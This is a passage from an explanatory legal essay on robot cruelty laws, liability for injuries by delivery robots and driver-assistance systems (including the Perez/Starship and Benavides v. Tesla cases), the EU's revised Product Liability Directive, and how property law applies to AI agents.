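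Authority can easily overcome this reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck and others, who repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave the robot the maximum 450-volt shock, compared with 40% in Milgram's equivalent experiment with a human victim.

People can also hesitate to harm a robot for reasons that have little to do with empathy. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked 65 people to hit Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot they had spent ten minutes with. All but three agreed, and the experimenter stopped them before they could strike. In interviews afterwards, 16 said they had felt a connection to Pepper, but 25 mentioned how expensive it looked, and seven had been working out how to do the most damage.

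Newer studies suggest that the robot's appearance and its cries both matter. In experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University, described in Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, most people would readily shake a silent robot to get out of a boring task, but chose the task when the robot made pitiful sounds.

For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues showed 201 people a short video of someone abusing a mechanical spider, a two-legged robot or a Unitree robot. The paper calls the Unitree robot humanoid in some places and four-legged in others, but *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), which seems to use the same participants, identifies it as the humanoid G1. Viewers' anger averaged 3.0 for the spider and just over 4 for each of the others. The robots' looks may not explain the whole difference, because the abuse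 differed too. The spider lost its legs one by one, while people kicked the two-legged robot and hit and taunted the humanoid.

People also disapprove of aggression towards devices that do not look alive. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) compared aggression towards a robot, a smart speaker and a tablet. About 61% of participants perceived mistreatment when the aggression was only audible, and 85% when it was physical as well. They seem to have perceived it at least as readily with the speaker as with the robot.

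None of this shows how people who abuse robots go on to treat people or animals. Flattery knew of no study showing that abusing robots causes people to mistreat humans or animals, and no later experiment appears to have shown it. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites a finding that children with a pet dog at home treated robot dogs better, but that link runs from animals to robots.

The closest newer evidence comes from *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), which reports two experiments with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. Some were told that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person, though it was always a simple program. Everyone then played with a real person. In the first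 experiment, the odds of cooperating with that person were about half as high among those who thought they had been playing a bot, even after adjusting for each participant's earlier behaviour. Behaviour towards machines can evidently carry over to people. But nobody abused anything in these games, and merely believing that the partner was a bot reduced later cooperation, which a cruelty offence would not prevent.

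Other research suggests that such an offence might backfire. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five experiments on whether AI that seems to have human emotional abilities makes people more willing to mistreat human workers. The researchers think seeing machines as more human may change people's idea of what a human being is. A law that encouraged people to treat robots as creatures with feelings could strengthen this effect.

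Supporters of the indirect argument often point to animals instead. Ozturk cites an analysis of Chicago police records in which 65% of people arrested for animal cruelty were later arrested for violence against a person. Animal cruelty is therefore a useful warning sign, but the figure does not show that it causes violence against people. Someone who lacks empathy may hurt both animals and people. The same could be true of people who torture robots, in which case banning the torture would remove the warning sign without making those people less dangerous. Ozturk also suggests that robots may give some people a harmless outlet, and doubts that researchers could ethically test either theory.

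Even proof that mistreating robots makes people treat each other worse would not settle whether the law should forbid it. Flattery points out that alcohol and stressful jobs may also have this effect, and hardly anyone would ban all of them. After a talk by Darling in 2013, Tim Davies of Harvard's Berkman Center objected that her argument concerns character, whereas law generally deals with consequences (Zuckerman, *Kate Darling on robot ethics*). Ozturk replies by citing the British judge Patrick Devlin, who thought that a society may use criminal law to defend its shared morality. But Devlin's argument requires a shared judgement, and Yang and colleagues found none among their participants. One said that robots were already protected by "property law", while others wanted protection like that given to animals.

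An offence would also be hard to define. Darling suggests covering embodied objects that behave with some autonomy and are designed to interact socially with people. This definition would exclude a six-legged military robot that cleared mines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. A definition broad enough to include that robot might discourage people from sending machines into minefields in place of soldiers. The offence would also need an exception for testing, because engineers kick walking robots to test their balance, and banning this would make robots less safe.

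Flattery argues that if abusing sentient-looking robots corrupts people, makers should avoid building such robots unless they have a good reason. Yang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, human-like features for robots that strangers are likely to attack. Flattery's advice fits the indirect argument better, since that argument is about protecting people.

### People who love a robot they don't own

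The second argument for an offence is that children and patients may become deeply attached to a robot that belongs to somebody else. The owner can foresee that destroying it will hurt them, but property law gives only the owner a claim. Supporters of this argument conclude that the law should restrain the owner for the sake of the children and patients, even if destroying robots makes nobody crueller.

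People do become attached to robots. Darling reports that most patients who use Paro, a robotic seal found in nursing homes, treat it as if it were alive, and that small children are often unsure whether social robots feel pain. It is harder to say whether these people need a new criminal offence to protect them or could rely on ordinary private law.

Contract can help some people who are attached to robots they don't own. A family choosing a nursing home could ask it to promise that a resident will keep the same Paro, with its memory intact. American courts seldom award damages for distress over a breach of contract, but they make an exception where serious distress was a particularly likely result, which would arguably cover such a promise. Contract may also be the better tool against makers. When Sony ended technical support for its AIBO robot dogs, some Japanese owners held Buddhist funerals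 for them (University of Melbourne's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*). A promise of long-term support would have helped those mourners, but a law restraining owners would not have, because they owned the robots themselves. Contract does not help a young child attached to the family robot, because she has no contract with her parents about it.

A child who loves a robot might have a claim for emotional harm if its owner destroys it to torment her. In most US states, a person is liable for intentionally or recklessly causing severe distress by extreme and outrageous conduct. English law is stricter and requires physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

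If the owner was merely careless, the child will probably get nothing. American courts usually compensate distress caused by carelessness only when the claimant was in physical danger or saw a close relative hurt. They are similarly strict about pets. In 2013 the Texas Supreme Court refused damages for sentimental value to a family whose dog a shelter worker had put down by mistake. It would be odd to give the child more for a robot than that family got for a dog.

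A modest reform would suit this argument better than a cruelty offence. California's family courts can order a family member not to destroy personal property, and can give the person seeking protection exclusive care of a pet. The legislature could extend the rule on pets to companion robots. A judge could then keep a robot away from someone who threatens to smash it, without deciding whether it feels anything.

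### Robots that might have experiences

The third argument is about the robot's own welfare. In Flattery's outline, any sentient being matters morally, and people have a reason to give legal protection to any being that matters morally. This argument applies to a robot only if the robot is sentient or there is a serious chance that it is.

Many philosophers think that sentience is enough to make a being matter morally, though Kant did not. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh base moral status on relationships rather than inner properties. Some philosophers accept that sentience is enough but deny that a machine could ever be sentient. Flattery doesn't expect the dispute over machine sentience to end soon, because it depends on unsolved questions about what minds are.

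Behaviour is weaker evidence of pain in robots than in animals. A dog's yelp suggests pain partly because dogs and humans share much of their nervous system and evolutionary history, whereas Wieringa's robot cried because someone had equipped it to play a recording. Observers are also unreliable. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* discusses the "harm-made mind effect", people's tendency to attribute more of a mind to something when they see it deliberately harmed. Conversely, a robot may never complain only because its maker prevented it from doing so. Better evidence would have to come from how the machine works inside, but interpreting that evidence would require a theory of which internal processes produce experience, and no such theory has general support.

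A legislature could sensibly respond to this uncertainty by copying the English rule on invertebrates. It could allow ministers or an agency to protect a particular kind of robot once there is good scientific evidence that it can suffer. Owners would lose nothing in the meantime, whereas a statute declaring all AI non-sentient would decide the question before there was enough evidence. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose work Flattery discusses, argues instead that designers should not make robots that can suffer, or at least not ones that people could own.

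If such robots did exist, lawmakers would have to decide what to protect them from. In 2015 vandals in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a talking robot that travelled by hitchhiking. In response, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Destroying a robot is like destroying a rowboat* that killing a human being destroys a consciousness, but somebody can load a robot's backup onto new hardware. Even if people came to treat robots as having humanlike rights, he reasoned, smashing the body would be mere vandalism, while destroying the robot and every backup would be murder. He allowed that the destruction might be worse if robots felt pain, but saw no reason why they would.

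Volokh's comparison works best for a robot with a recent backup, although whatever the robot experienced since that backup is still lost. The comparison also assumes that the restored robot is the same individual. If the owner loads the backup into a second body while the first is still running, there are two robots, and it is hard to see why the second's existence would mean that smashing the first does it no harm. Volokh could answer that only the memories and character matter, whichever body carries them, which is a respectable but disputed view of personal identity.

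The comparison does much less to excuse torture. Restoring a robot from a backup made the day before would erase its memory of the pain, but the pain would still have happened. A patient who has surgery without anaesthetic suffers, even if a drug makes her forget it. Backups could even make matters worse, since an owner could restore the same robot every evening and torture it again. Volokh doubts that robots will feel pain, but this is a prediction about engineering, and the third argument applies only if it turns out to be wrong.

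A law for sentient robots would therefore have to protect both a robot's interest in not suffering and its interest in not losing the last copy of itself. Cruelty law provides a model for the first but not the second, because the person who destroys the last copy may only be deleting a file. That person may also work for the maker, which could end thousands of robots by closing a server, without touching their bodies.

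### A father, a daughter and a hammer

Suppose a father buys a companion robot that talks to his six-year-old daughter every evening. One night he loses his temper and smashes it with a hammer while she watches.

His legal position depends first on who owned the robot. If he gave it to her for her birthday, it is probably hers, and he has damaged someone else's property. An adult could sue for its value on her behalf, though a prosecutor might well decline to bring charges. If he bought it with money that he and his wife own jointly, he may have committed vandalism in California, where an appeal court held in *People v. Wallace* (2004) that a spouse can be guilty of vandalising the couple's shared property. If the robot was his alone, he has committed no property offence.

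His daughter's claim for emotional harm depends on why he did it and how badly it affected her. It is strongest if he meant to punish or frighten her. Some states, however, restrict children's lawsuits against their parents. If he often breaks things to intimidate the family, a court could also issue a protective order.

The indirect argument would make him a criminal even if she had been asleep upstairs, because the concern is what the act does to his character. Her presence adds the worry that she will learn from him. The evidence for either effect is too weak to justify convicting him.

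Under the argument from attachment, the law would address what she has lost. If the maker still has the robot's memory, the most useful remedy may be to order her father to pay to restore it in a new body. She might get her companion back, but she would still have seen her father destroy it.

On the third argument, the father would also have to answer for anything the robot experienced. With today's evidence, a prosecutor could not prove that it experienced anything. If new evidence showed that it had felt pain, restoring the backup would not excuse him for causing that pain, and deleting the backup as well would be a second and perhaps more serious wrong.

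## Who pays when a robot injures someone?

On 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, let a food-delivery robot pass her on the sidewalk and then stepped behind it to cross. The robot reversed into her and knocked her onto her back. It then drove forward a few feet, reversed towards her again and stopped just short. Van Buhler (2023) describes the accident from security-camera footage in a campus police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*, and records no crime.

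Perez has sued Starship Technologies, which built and ran the robot. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that she says she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment. She claims both negligence and strict product liability, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). Press coverage in July 2026 mentioned no ruling. Arizona normally allows two years for injury claims, so if she did not file until 2026, Starship may argue that she was too late.

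Workers' compensation normally prevents an employee from suing her employer over an accident at work, but it does not stop her from suing another company. Since Perez cannot sue the robot, she has to show why Starship, or somebody working for it, should pay.

### Was the operator careless?

To win a negligence claim, Perez must prove that Starship failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injuries. She might argue that a careful company would have fitted better rear sensors, tested how its robots reverse near people, or kept them away from a busy garage entrance.

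The footage only partly helps her. Shortly before the accident, the same robot had stopped and backed up when a car tried to enter the garage, which seems sensible. When it hit Perez, Van Buhler could see no car or other obstacle in front of it. This suggests that something went wrong with the robot, but not that anyone at Starship was careless, since competent engineers can miss a fault.

Two doctrines could help Perez show that Starship was careless. Breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness, and Perez alleges that Starship broke traffic law by failing to yield to a pedestrian. She could also rely on the rule behind Calo's barrel example, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. That rule requires exclusive control, which is less of a problem here than Calo feared because Starship makes, runs and monitors its robots. Perez would also have to persuade the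 court that delivery robots do not usually reverse into people unless somebody has been careless, and courts have little experience with such accidents.

The defendant may also blame the victim. In Austin, a man on an electric bicycle is seeking up to $250,000 from Avride, another robot company, over a collision in September 2024. According to Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025), he says the robot failed to give way at an intersection, while Avride denies the claim and alleges that his own negligence contributed. Under Texas law, he would recover nothing if a jury put more than half the fault on him. Under Arizona law, a jury that thought Perez had walked too close to the robot would only reduce her damages.

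### The person watching the screen

Arizona requires a company that runs delivery robots to have an agent who actively monitors each robot and can take control of it. Perez is also suing this remote operator, whom her complaint does not name. She alleges that the operator either failed to step in or steered the robot into her.

If that person was a Starship employee, vicarious liability would make the company pay for the employee's carelessness on the job, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. Perez would still have to prove that the employee was careless. An employee who steered a robot backwards without looking probably was careless, but one who failed to stop a sudden reversal may have had less than a second to react.

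A Starship employee told police that 19 robots were out that morning. The police report does not record how many people were monitoring them. If one person had to watch all 19, it would be hard to blame that person for missing a single movement, but easier to blame Starship for employing too few people.

The claim is harder to win if the supervisor works for an outside contractor, perhaps in another country. A company is usually not liable for a contractor's carelessness unless it controls how the contractor works or the law forbids it to delegate the duty. Perez could argue that Arizona's monitoring duty cannot be delegated, because it would protect pedestrians poorly if companies could escape it by outsourcing.

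Treating robots as things also limits vicarious liability. If a human courier had carelessly backed a handcart into Perez, the courier's employer would have had to pay. A robot can't commit a tort, so if it makes the same movement and no human was careless, there is no wrong for which its operator can be vicariously liable. A legislature could change this without making the robot a legal person, by requiring the operator to pay whenever the robot does something that would have been careless in a human courier.

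### Was the robot defective?

Perez can sue under strict product liability, which focuses on the quality of the product rather than the defendant's conduct, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained in *Michael v. FCA US LLC* (2023). American courts have long allowed injured bystanders to bring such claims, so Perez can bring one without having bought a robot or ordered a meal.

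Strict product liability is aimed at sellers, and nobody bought this robot. Starship could therefore argue that it built the robot for its own use and sold only a delivery service. Courts have extended the doctrine to companies that lease out goods, but a machine that its maker keeps and operates is a harder case. If Starship won this point, a company that runs its own robots would face a less strict rule than one that sells them, although both put pedestrians in the same danger.

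**Manufacturing defects.** A robot has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, for instance because a worker left a rear sensor unplugged. The maker is liable for the resulting injury no matter how careful the factory was. This is often the easiest defect to prove in a ladder or a bottle, because the victim can compare the broken one with a sound one. That comparison helps less with software, because every robot in the fleet may have the same bug. If so, the robot that hit Perez matches its maker's design, and she has to argue that the design itself is defective.

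**Design defects.** California, Florida and Arizona use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its advantages.

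Relying on the consumer expectations test would be risky for Perez, even though it looks ideal because most people would expect a delivery robot not to reverse into a pedestrian. The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows the risk of using this test for a complicated machine. Mallory Harcourt had left her key fob in her four-day-old Tesla when her two-year-old son climbed in. The car had no start button, so he only had to press the brake and move the gear selector before he could drive. He drove into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. She argued that no ordinary consumer expects a toddler to be able to start a car, and she gave up any claim under the risk-benefit test.

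The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, and the appeal court agreed. Consumers have "minimum safety assumptions" about some things, such as a handrail on a bus or a car not exploding at a traffic light, but the court did not think they had any about how this car's combination of safety features should respond to a toddler. The trial judge said Harcourt might be right that the car was defective but had chosen the wrong test for proving it.

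Perez could argue that her accident is closer to the exploding car, because anyone can understand that a machine has failed when it suddenly backs into someone with nothing in front of it. Starship could reply that ordinary people don't know how well a robot's cameras and software should detect a person behind it. Perez has the better argument based on the footage, but after *Harcourt* she would be unwise to rely on that argument alone.

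The risk-utility test requires more evidence. In California, the plaintiff must show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. Florida requires the plaintiff to prove more. She must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

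For a delivery robot, the alternative might be software that makes it pause and beep before reversing. An expert could test this on a similar robot and compare the number of collisions. The maker might answer that robots that pause whenever someone is nearby would block the sidewalk or stay too long in the path of a turning car. A jury can weigh these arguments without working out exactly why the software made the robot reverse.

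**Missing warnings.** A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a danger. Pedestrians don't read a robot's manual, so the useful warnings are a reversing alarm or instructions to the operator about the robot's blind spots. The victim has to show that a better warning would have prevented the accident. This claim is weak against Starship as the maker, because Starship was also the operator it should have warned. The claim would be stronger if a restaurant had bought the robot and the maker hadn't mentioned a blind spot.

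### What happened in the Tesla case

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered most of these arguments. The case concerned a driver-assistance system in an ordinary car with a human at the wheel, so the jury had to divide the blame between the manufacturer and the driver, who was supposed to supervise the system. A jury may one day have to do the same for the maker of a delivery robot and its remote operator.

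The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. The system would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

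McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking, and Tesla argued that he was the sole cause of the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed a system that encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't intended for, although General Motors already restricted its own system to suitable roads. In three months Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often restored it by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.

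Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom still let the claim go to a jury, because an accident can have more than one legal cause and McGee had testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision. She also allowed the claim about warnings. The manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and similar roads, but she thought a jury could find that the danger of relying on something called "Autopilot" was not obvious. She dismissed the claim that the car had a manufacturing defect, as Fortune (2025) reports.

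In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled a separate suit. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

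Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July, several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber's coalition objects to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million.

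The verdict helps people hit by machines more than it helps the people supervising them. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If fault were split the same way, an injured driver would collect nothing from Tesla in most states, because those states bar claims by people who are mostly to blame.

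### Where proof becomes hard

Calo's worry that unforeseen robot behaviour could leave a victim without a perpetrator is partly overstated. In negligence, the defendant usually must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. Anyone who puts a heavy machine on a sidewalk can foresee that it may knock somebody down, even if its builders can't explain why it reversed. The problem is more serious when the kind of harm is new. If a household robot learned to heat a room by leaving the oven open and filled the house with gas, its maker would have a better argument that no reasonable company would have thought of it.

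Under Florida law, a defect must have existed both while the maker still had the product and at the time of the accident. This rule is awkward for a robot whose maker keeps changing its software after the sale. If a later update causes an accident, the maker can argue that the robot it sold was sound. The victim could argue that the update is itself a product, a question American courts have not settled, or sue the maker for writing it carelessly. Suing a maker for no longer sending updates is even harder. American makers sometimes have to warn about dangers they discover after a sale, but they seldom have to repair the product unless a regulator orders it or they have promised to.

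If a company corrects its software after an accident, American courts generally won't let the victim use the correction to prove that the old version was defective, because allowing this could make companies afraid to make repairs. To prove the defect, the victim therefore needs a copy of the software that was running at the time of the accident, saved before an update replaces it.

**More than one company may have to pay.** Conor Shannon, a cyclist in Jersey City, suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury when an Uber Eats robot made by Avride collided with him. In May 2026 his lawyers, Davis, Saperstein & Salomon (2026), announced that he had hired them to pursue claims against both companies. He had not yet sued by 17 July, when *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reported that he planned to. Perez's accident happened almost three years before Shannon's,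 although one of Shannon's lawyers suggested that his might be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously hurting someone.

Uber could say that it only arranged the delivery. Avride could point to whoever supplied the sensor, the map or the remote staff. A component supplier is generally liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into a robot that was defective as a result. Open-source software complicates liability further. In *Legal Issues with Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, the lawyer Diana Cooper observes that a developer who invites other people to modify a robot can hardly complain that they misused it, and cannot warn them about a product that doesn't exist yet. She and Calo have suggested licences that forbid harmful uses and require whoever breaks the terms to cover the developer's losses. Such a licence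 would move the cost between companies, but a pedestrian who never agreed to it could still sue.

In many states, including Arizona, each defendant usually pays only the share of the damages that matches its share of the fault. A victim who proves that a bankrupt sensor company was 60% responsible will collect only the other 40%. Contracts between the companies may decide who ultimately pays, but she is unlikely to see them before she sues.

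The best evidence of a robot accident is usually the robot's own recording, and the company being sued has it. Perez was lucky that the university had cameras. When the police asked for the robot's footage, a contact at Starship said it would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock. The contact also wanted Perez's details to offer her insurance information and "promo codes". The police report records no footage from the robot.

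In Philadelphia, a woman named Gordon-Washington tried to get the video after an Avride robot bumped into her. A city dispatcher suggested that she file a police report, which she thought would waste police time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Avride reported the incident to the state within 24 hours, as Pennsylvania requires, but such a report does not give the injured person the recording.

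An accident in Tallinn, Estonia, shows how much can depend on this data. On 26 October 2026 a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard but still hit it, and up to nine passengers were hurt. The bus company alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot waiting in a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Starship may well be right, but outsiders can't check the claim without its records.

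American victims can demand such records once they have filed a suit, and a judge can punish a company that withholds them. This barely worked in the Tesla case. Electrek reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Few people with a broken wrist could pay for such an investigation, and no lawyer would fund it for a share of a small award.

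### Owners, dogs and dynamite

None of these claims depends on who owns the robot. Suppose a hospital buys one and hires a specialist company to run it. If the robot hits a visitor, the hospital is not liable merely because it owns the robot, just as a person who lends a friend a hammer is not liable merely for owning it. The visitor would have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for example by ignoring complaints about the robot or choosing an operator it knew to be incompetent.

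Some places make exceptions for vehicles. In Florida, car owners are generally liable for the carelessness of anyone they let drive, and the state's courts have extended the rule to golf carts. But the rule still requires a careless driver, so it might not help someone injured by a robot that drove itself. In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually the person who controls it and pays its running costs, has to compensate people it injures even without proof of fault. Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h are traditionally exempt, which would cover most sidewalk robots. Since 2021, however, the exemption has not applied to vehicles operating under Germany's rules for autonomous driving. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car has to pay the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. That law was written for cars on roads, so it would probably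 not help Perez.

The law on animals is an older model, because animals are also property that moves around by itself and does things its owner did not intend. Under the usual American rule, the owner of a wild animal such as a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. The owner of a dog or a horse pays without being at fault only if he knew, or had reason to know, that it was unusually dangerous for its kind. Many states are stricter about dog bites. In Arizona, a dog's owner must pay if it bites someone in a public place, even if it had never bitten before, so Perez would have had an easier case if a dog had bitten her.

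Sandberg (2016), in *Law-abiding robots?*, suggests that the law could distinguish between robots in the same way. Owners of transparent, well-understood "domesticated" machines would be liable only for risks they could foresee, while owners of opaque "wild" ones would be strictly liable. He admits that people have far less experience of AI than of animals. The rule about known dangers is easier to adapt. If an operator's records showed that its robots had already reversed into people without reason, the next victim would not have to prove carelessness. Robots in a fleet run the same software, so one robot's behaviour would put the operator on notice about all of them, whereas one dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs.

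The rule for abnormally dangerous activities fits delivery robots less well. It makes people who use explosives, for example, pay for the resulting injuries even if they took every precaution. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful, and it must not be in common use. Using a small robot that moves at walking pace would probably fail the first requirement, and it will fail the second as well if such robots become common. A court might treat the use of a swarm of heavy demolition robots differently, at least while such robots remain uncommon.

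A legislature could make the operator or maker of any robot strictly liable. In 2016 a draft report in the European Parliament proposed this "as a rule", so that a victim would have to prove only the damage and the causal link. The same draft suggested that other parties should bear less responsibility as a robot became more autonomous. Sandberg warns that if his cleaning robot teaches itself to break windows, the humans may be "off the hook". Victims would then have less protection against the least predictable machines, where strict liability is most useful.

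### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has instead strengthened product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. "Put into service" covers a machine that a company uses commercially without first selling it, so European victims should not face the argument that Starship might make in Arizona.

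Which rules apply depends on when the robot came into use, not when the accident happens. The old rules still govern the robot in Tallinn and any other machine already in use, even if it injures someone in 2028. However, a company that substantially modifies an old robot after the deadline may be liable for it as a new product.

The directive answers several of the difficulties described above:

- **Software is a product**, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot is liable for the result.
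- **Responsibility continues after sale.** The maker is liable for defects caused by its own updates, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe, as long as these remain within its control.
- **Courts must consider learning.** When they decide whether a robot is defective, they have to take account of its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The directive's preamble states that a maker who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.
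- **Someone in Europe must answer for the product.** If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, she may be able to sue the warehouse company that handled the robot.

A victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, a test that resembles the consumer expectations test. The directive makes her case easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind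 of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

Another presumption applies when a victim has excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link despite the disclosed evidence, especially because of technical complexity. She then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to disprove it.

Perez would be in a much better position if her accident had happened in Munich with a robot put into service in 2027. Her two security videos would make the claim plausible, so she could ask for the logs. She could also argue that reversing into someone for no visible reason is an obvious malfunction. She would not receive punitive damages like those awarded against Tesla, because the directive provides only for compensation.

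Makers still escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence could become the main point of dispute in cases about robots that learn, since a maker might argue that no known test would have revealed the behaviour. But the standard is what science could have discovered rather than what the company checked, so a maker that skipped a simulation others were already using should lose.

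A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that would replace the country's Product Liability Act on that date. If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state. Britain is no longer bound by EU directives. It still uses an act based on the 1985 rules, and the Law Commission began reviewing that act in 2025.

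In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

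The withdrawal matters most when the maker and the operator are different companies. Suppose a hospital in Hamburg carelessly sends a robot down a crowded corridor and it injures a visitor. If the robot has no defect, its maker owes nothing. The visitor must then generally prove the hospital's fault under German law, without the disclosure and presumptions that she would have had against the maker. She would have a stronger claim in Lyon, because French law generally makes whoever has control of a thing pay for the harm it causes, even if they were not at fault.

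## Does the same law reach AI agents that have no body?

An AI agent can cost people money without touching anything. It may send a false message, buy the wrong goods or erase a file, and other people can delete, copy or hijack it. Like a robot, it is legally a thing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on their status. But many of the rules about damaging things, and about being hurt by them, assume that the things are physical.

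### What there is to own

A delivery robot is one object and usually has one owner, but the parts of an AI agent often belong to several companies. Suppose a travel agency uses an agent to rebook customers when airlines cancel their flights. The agent's model consists of weights, billions of numbers produced by training, which are stored on servers that a cloud company owns. The AI company keeps the weights as a trade secret and holds copyright in the software around them. Copyright may not cover the weights, because US law requires a human author and training sets the numbers automatically. The travel agency may own the copyright in its written instructions and the trade secrets in the agent's stored notes. The travel agency's account with the AI company is a set of contractual rights, which the AI company can often end at short notice.

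No one owns the whole agent, so the law that applies to an attack depends on which part the attacker interferes with, and how.

Ordinary property offences are a poor fit for the deletion of an AI agent. In English law, criminal damage covers only tangible property, and wiping a computer's contents does not count as damaging the computer unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. Prosecutors instead use the Computer Misuse Act 1990, under which impairing a program or data without authority carries up to ten years in prison. The US equivalent, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is the main federal anti-hacking statute. It also lets victims sue, but they normally have to show a loss of at least $5,000, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. If the travel agency can restore its agent from a backup in ten minutes,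 it may have no federal claim.

**Copying.** Copying an AI agent doesn't deprive its owner of it, so the law of theft is a poor fit. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance, meaning to return it, had not stolen the information in it. Trade secret law works better because it lets an AI company sue a person who obtains its weights by hacking or bribery, provided the company took reasonable steps to keep them secret and they have commercial value because they are secret. A company that publishes its weights gives up this protection.

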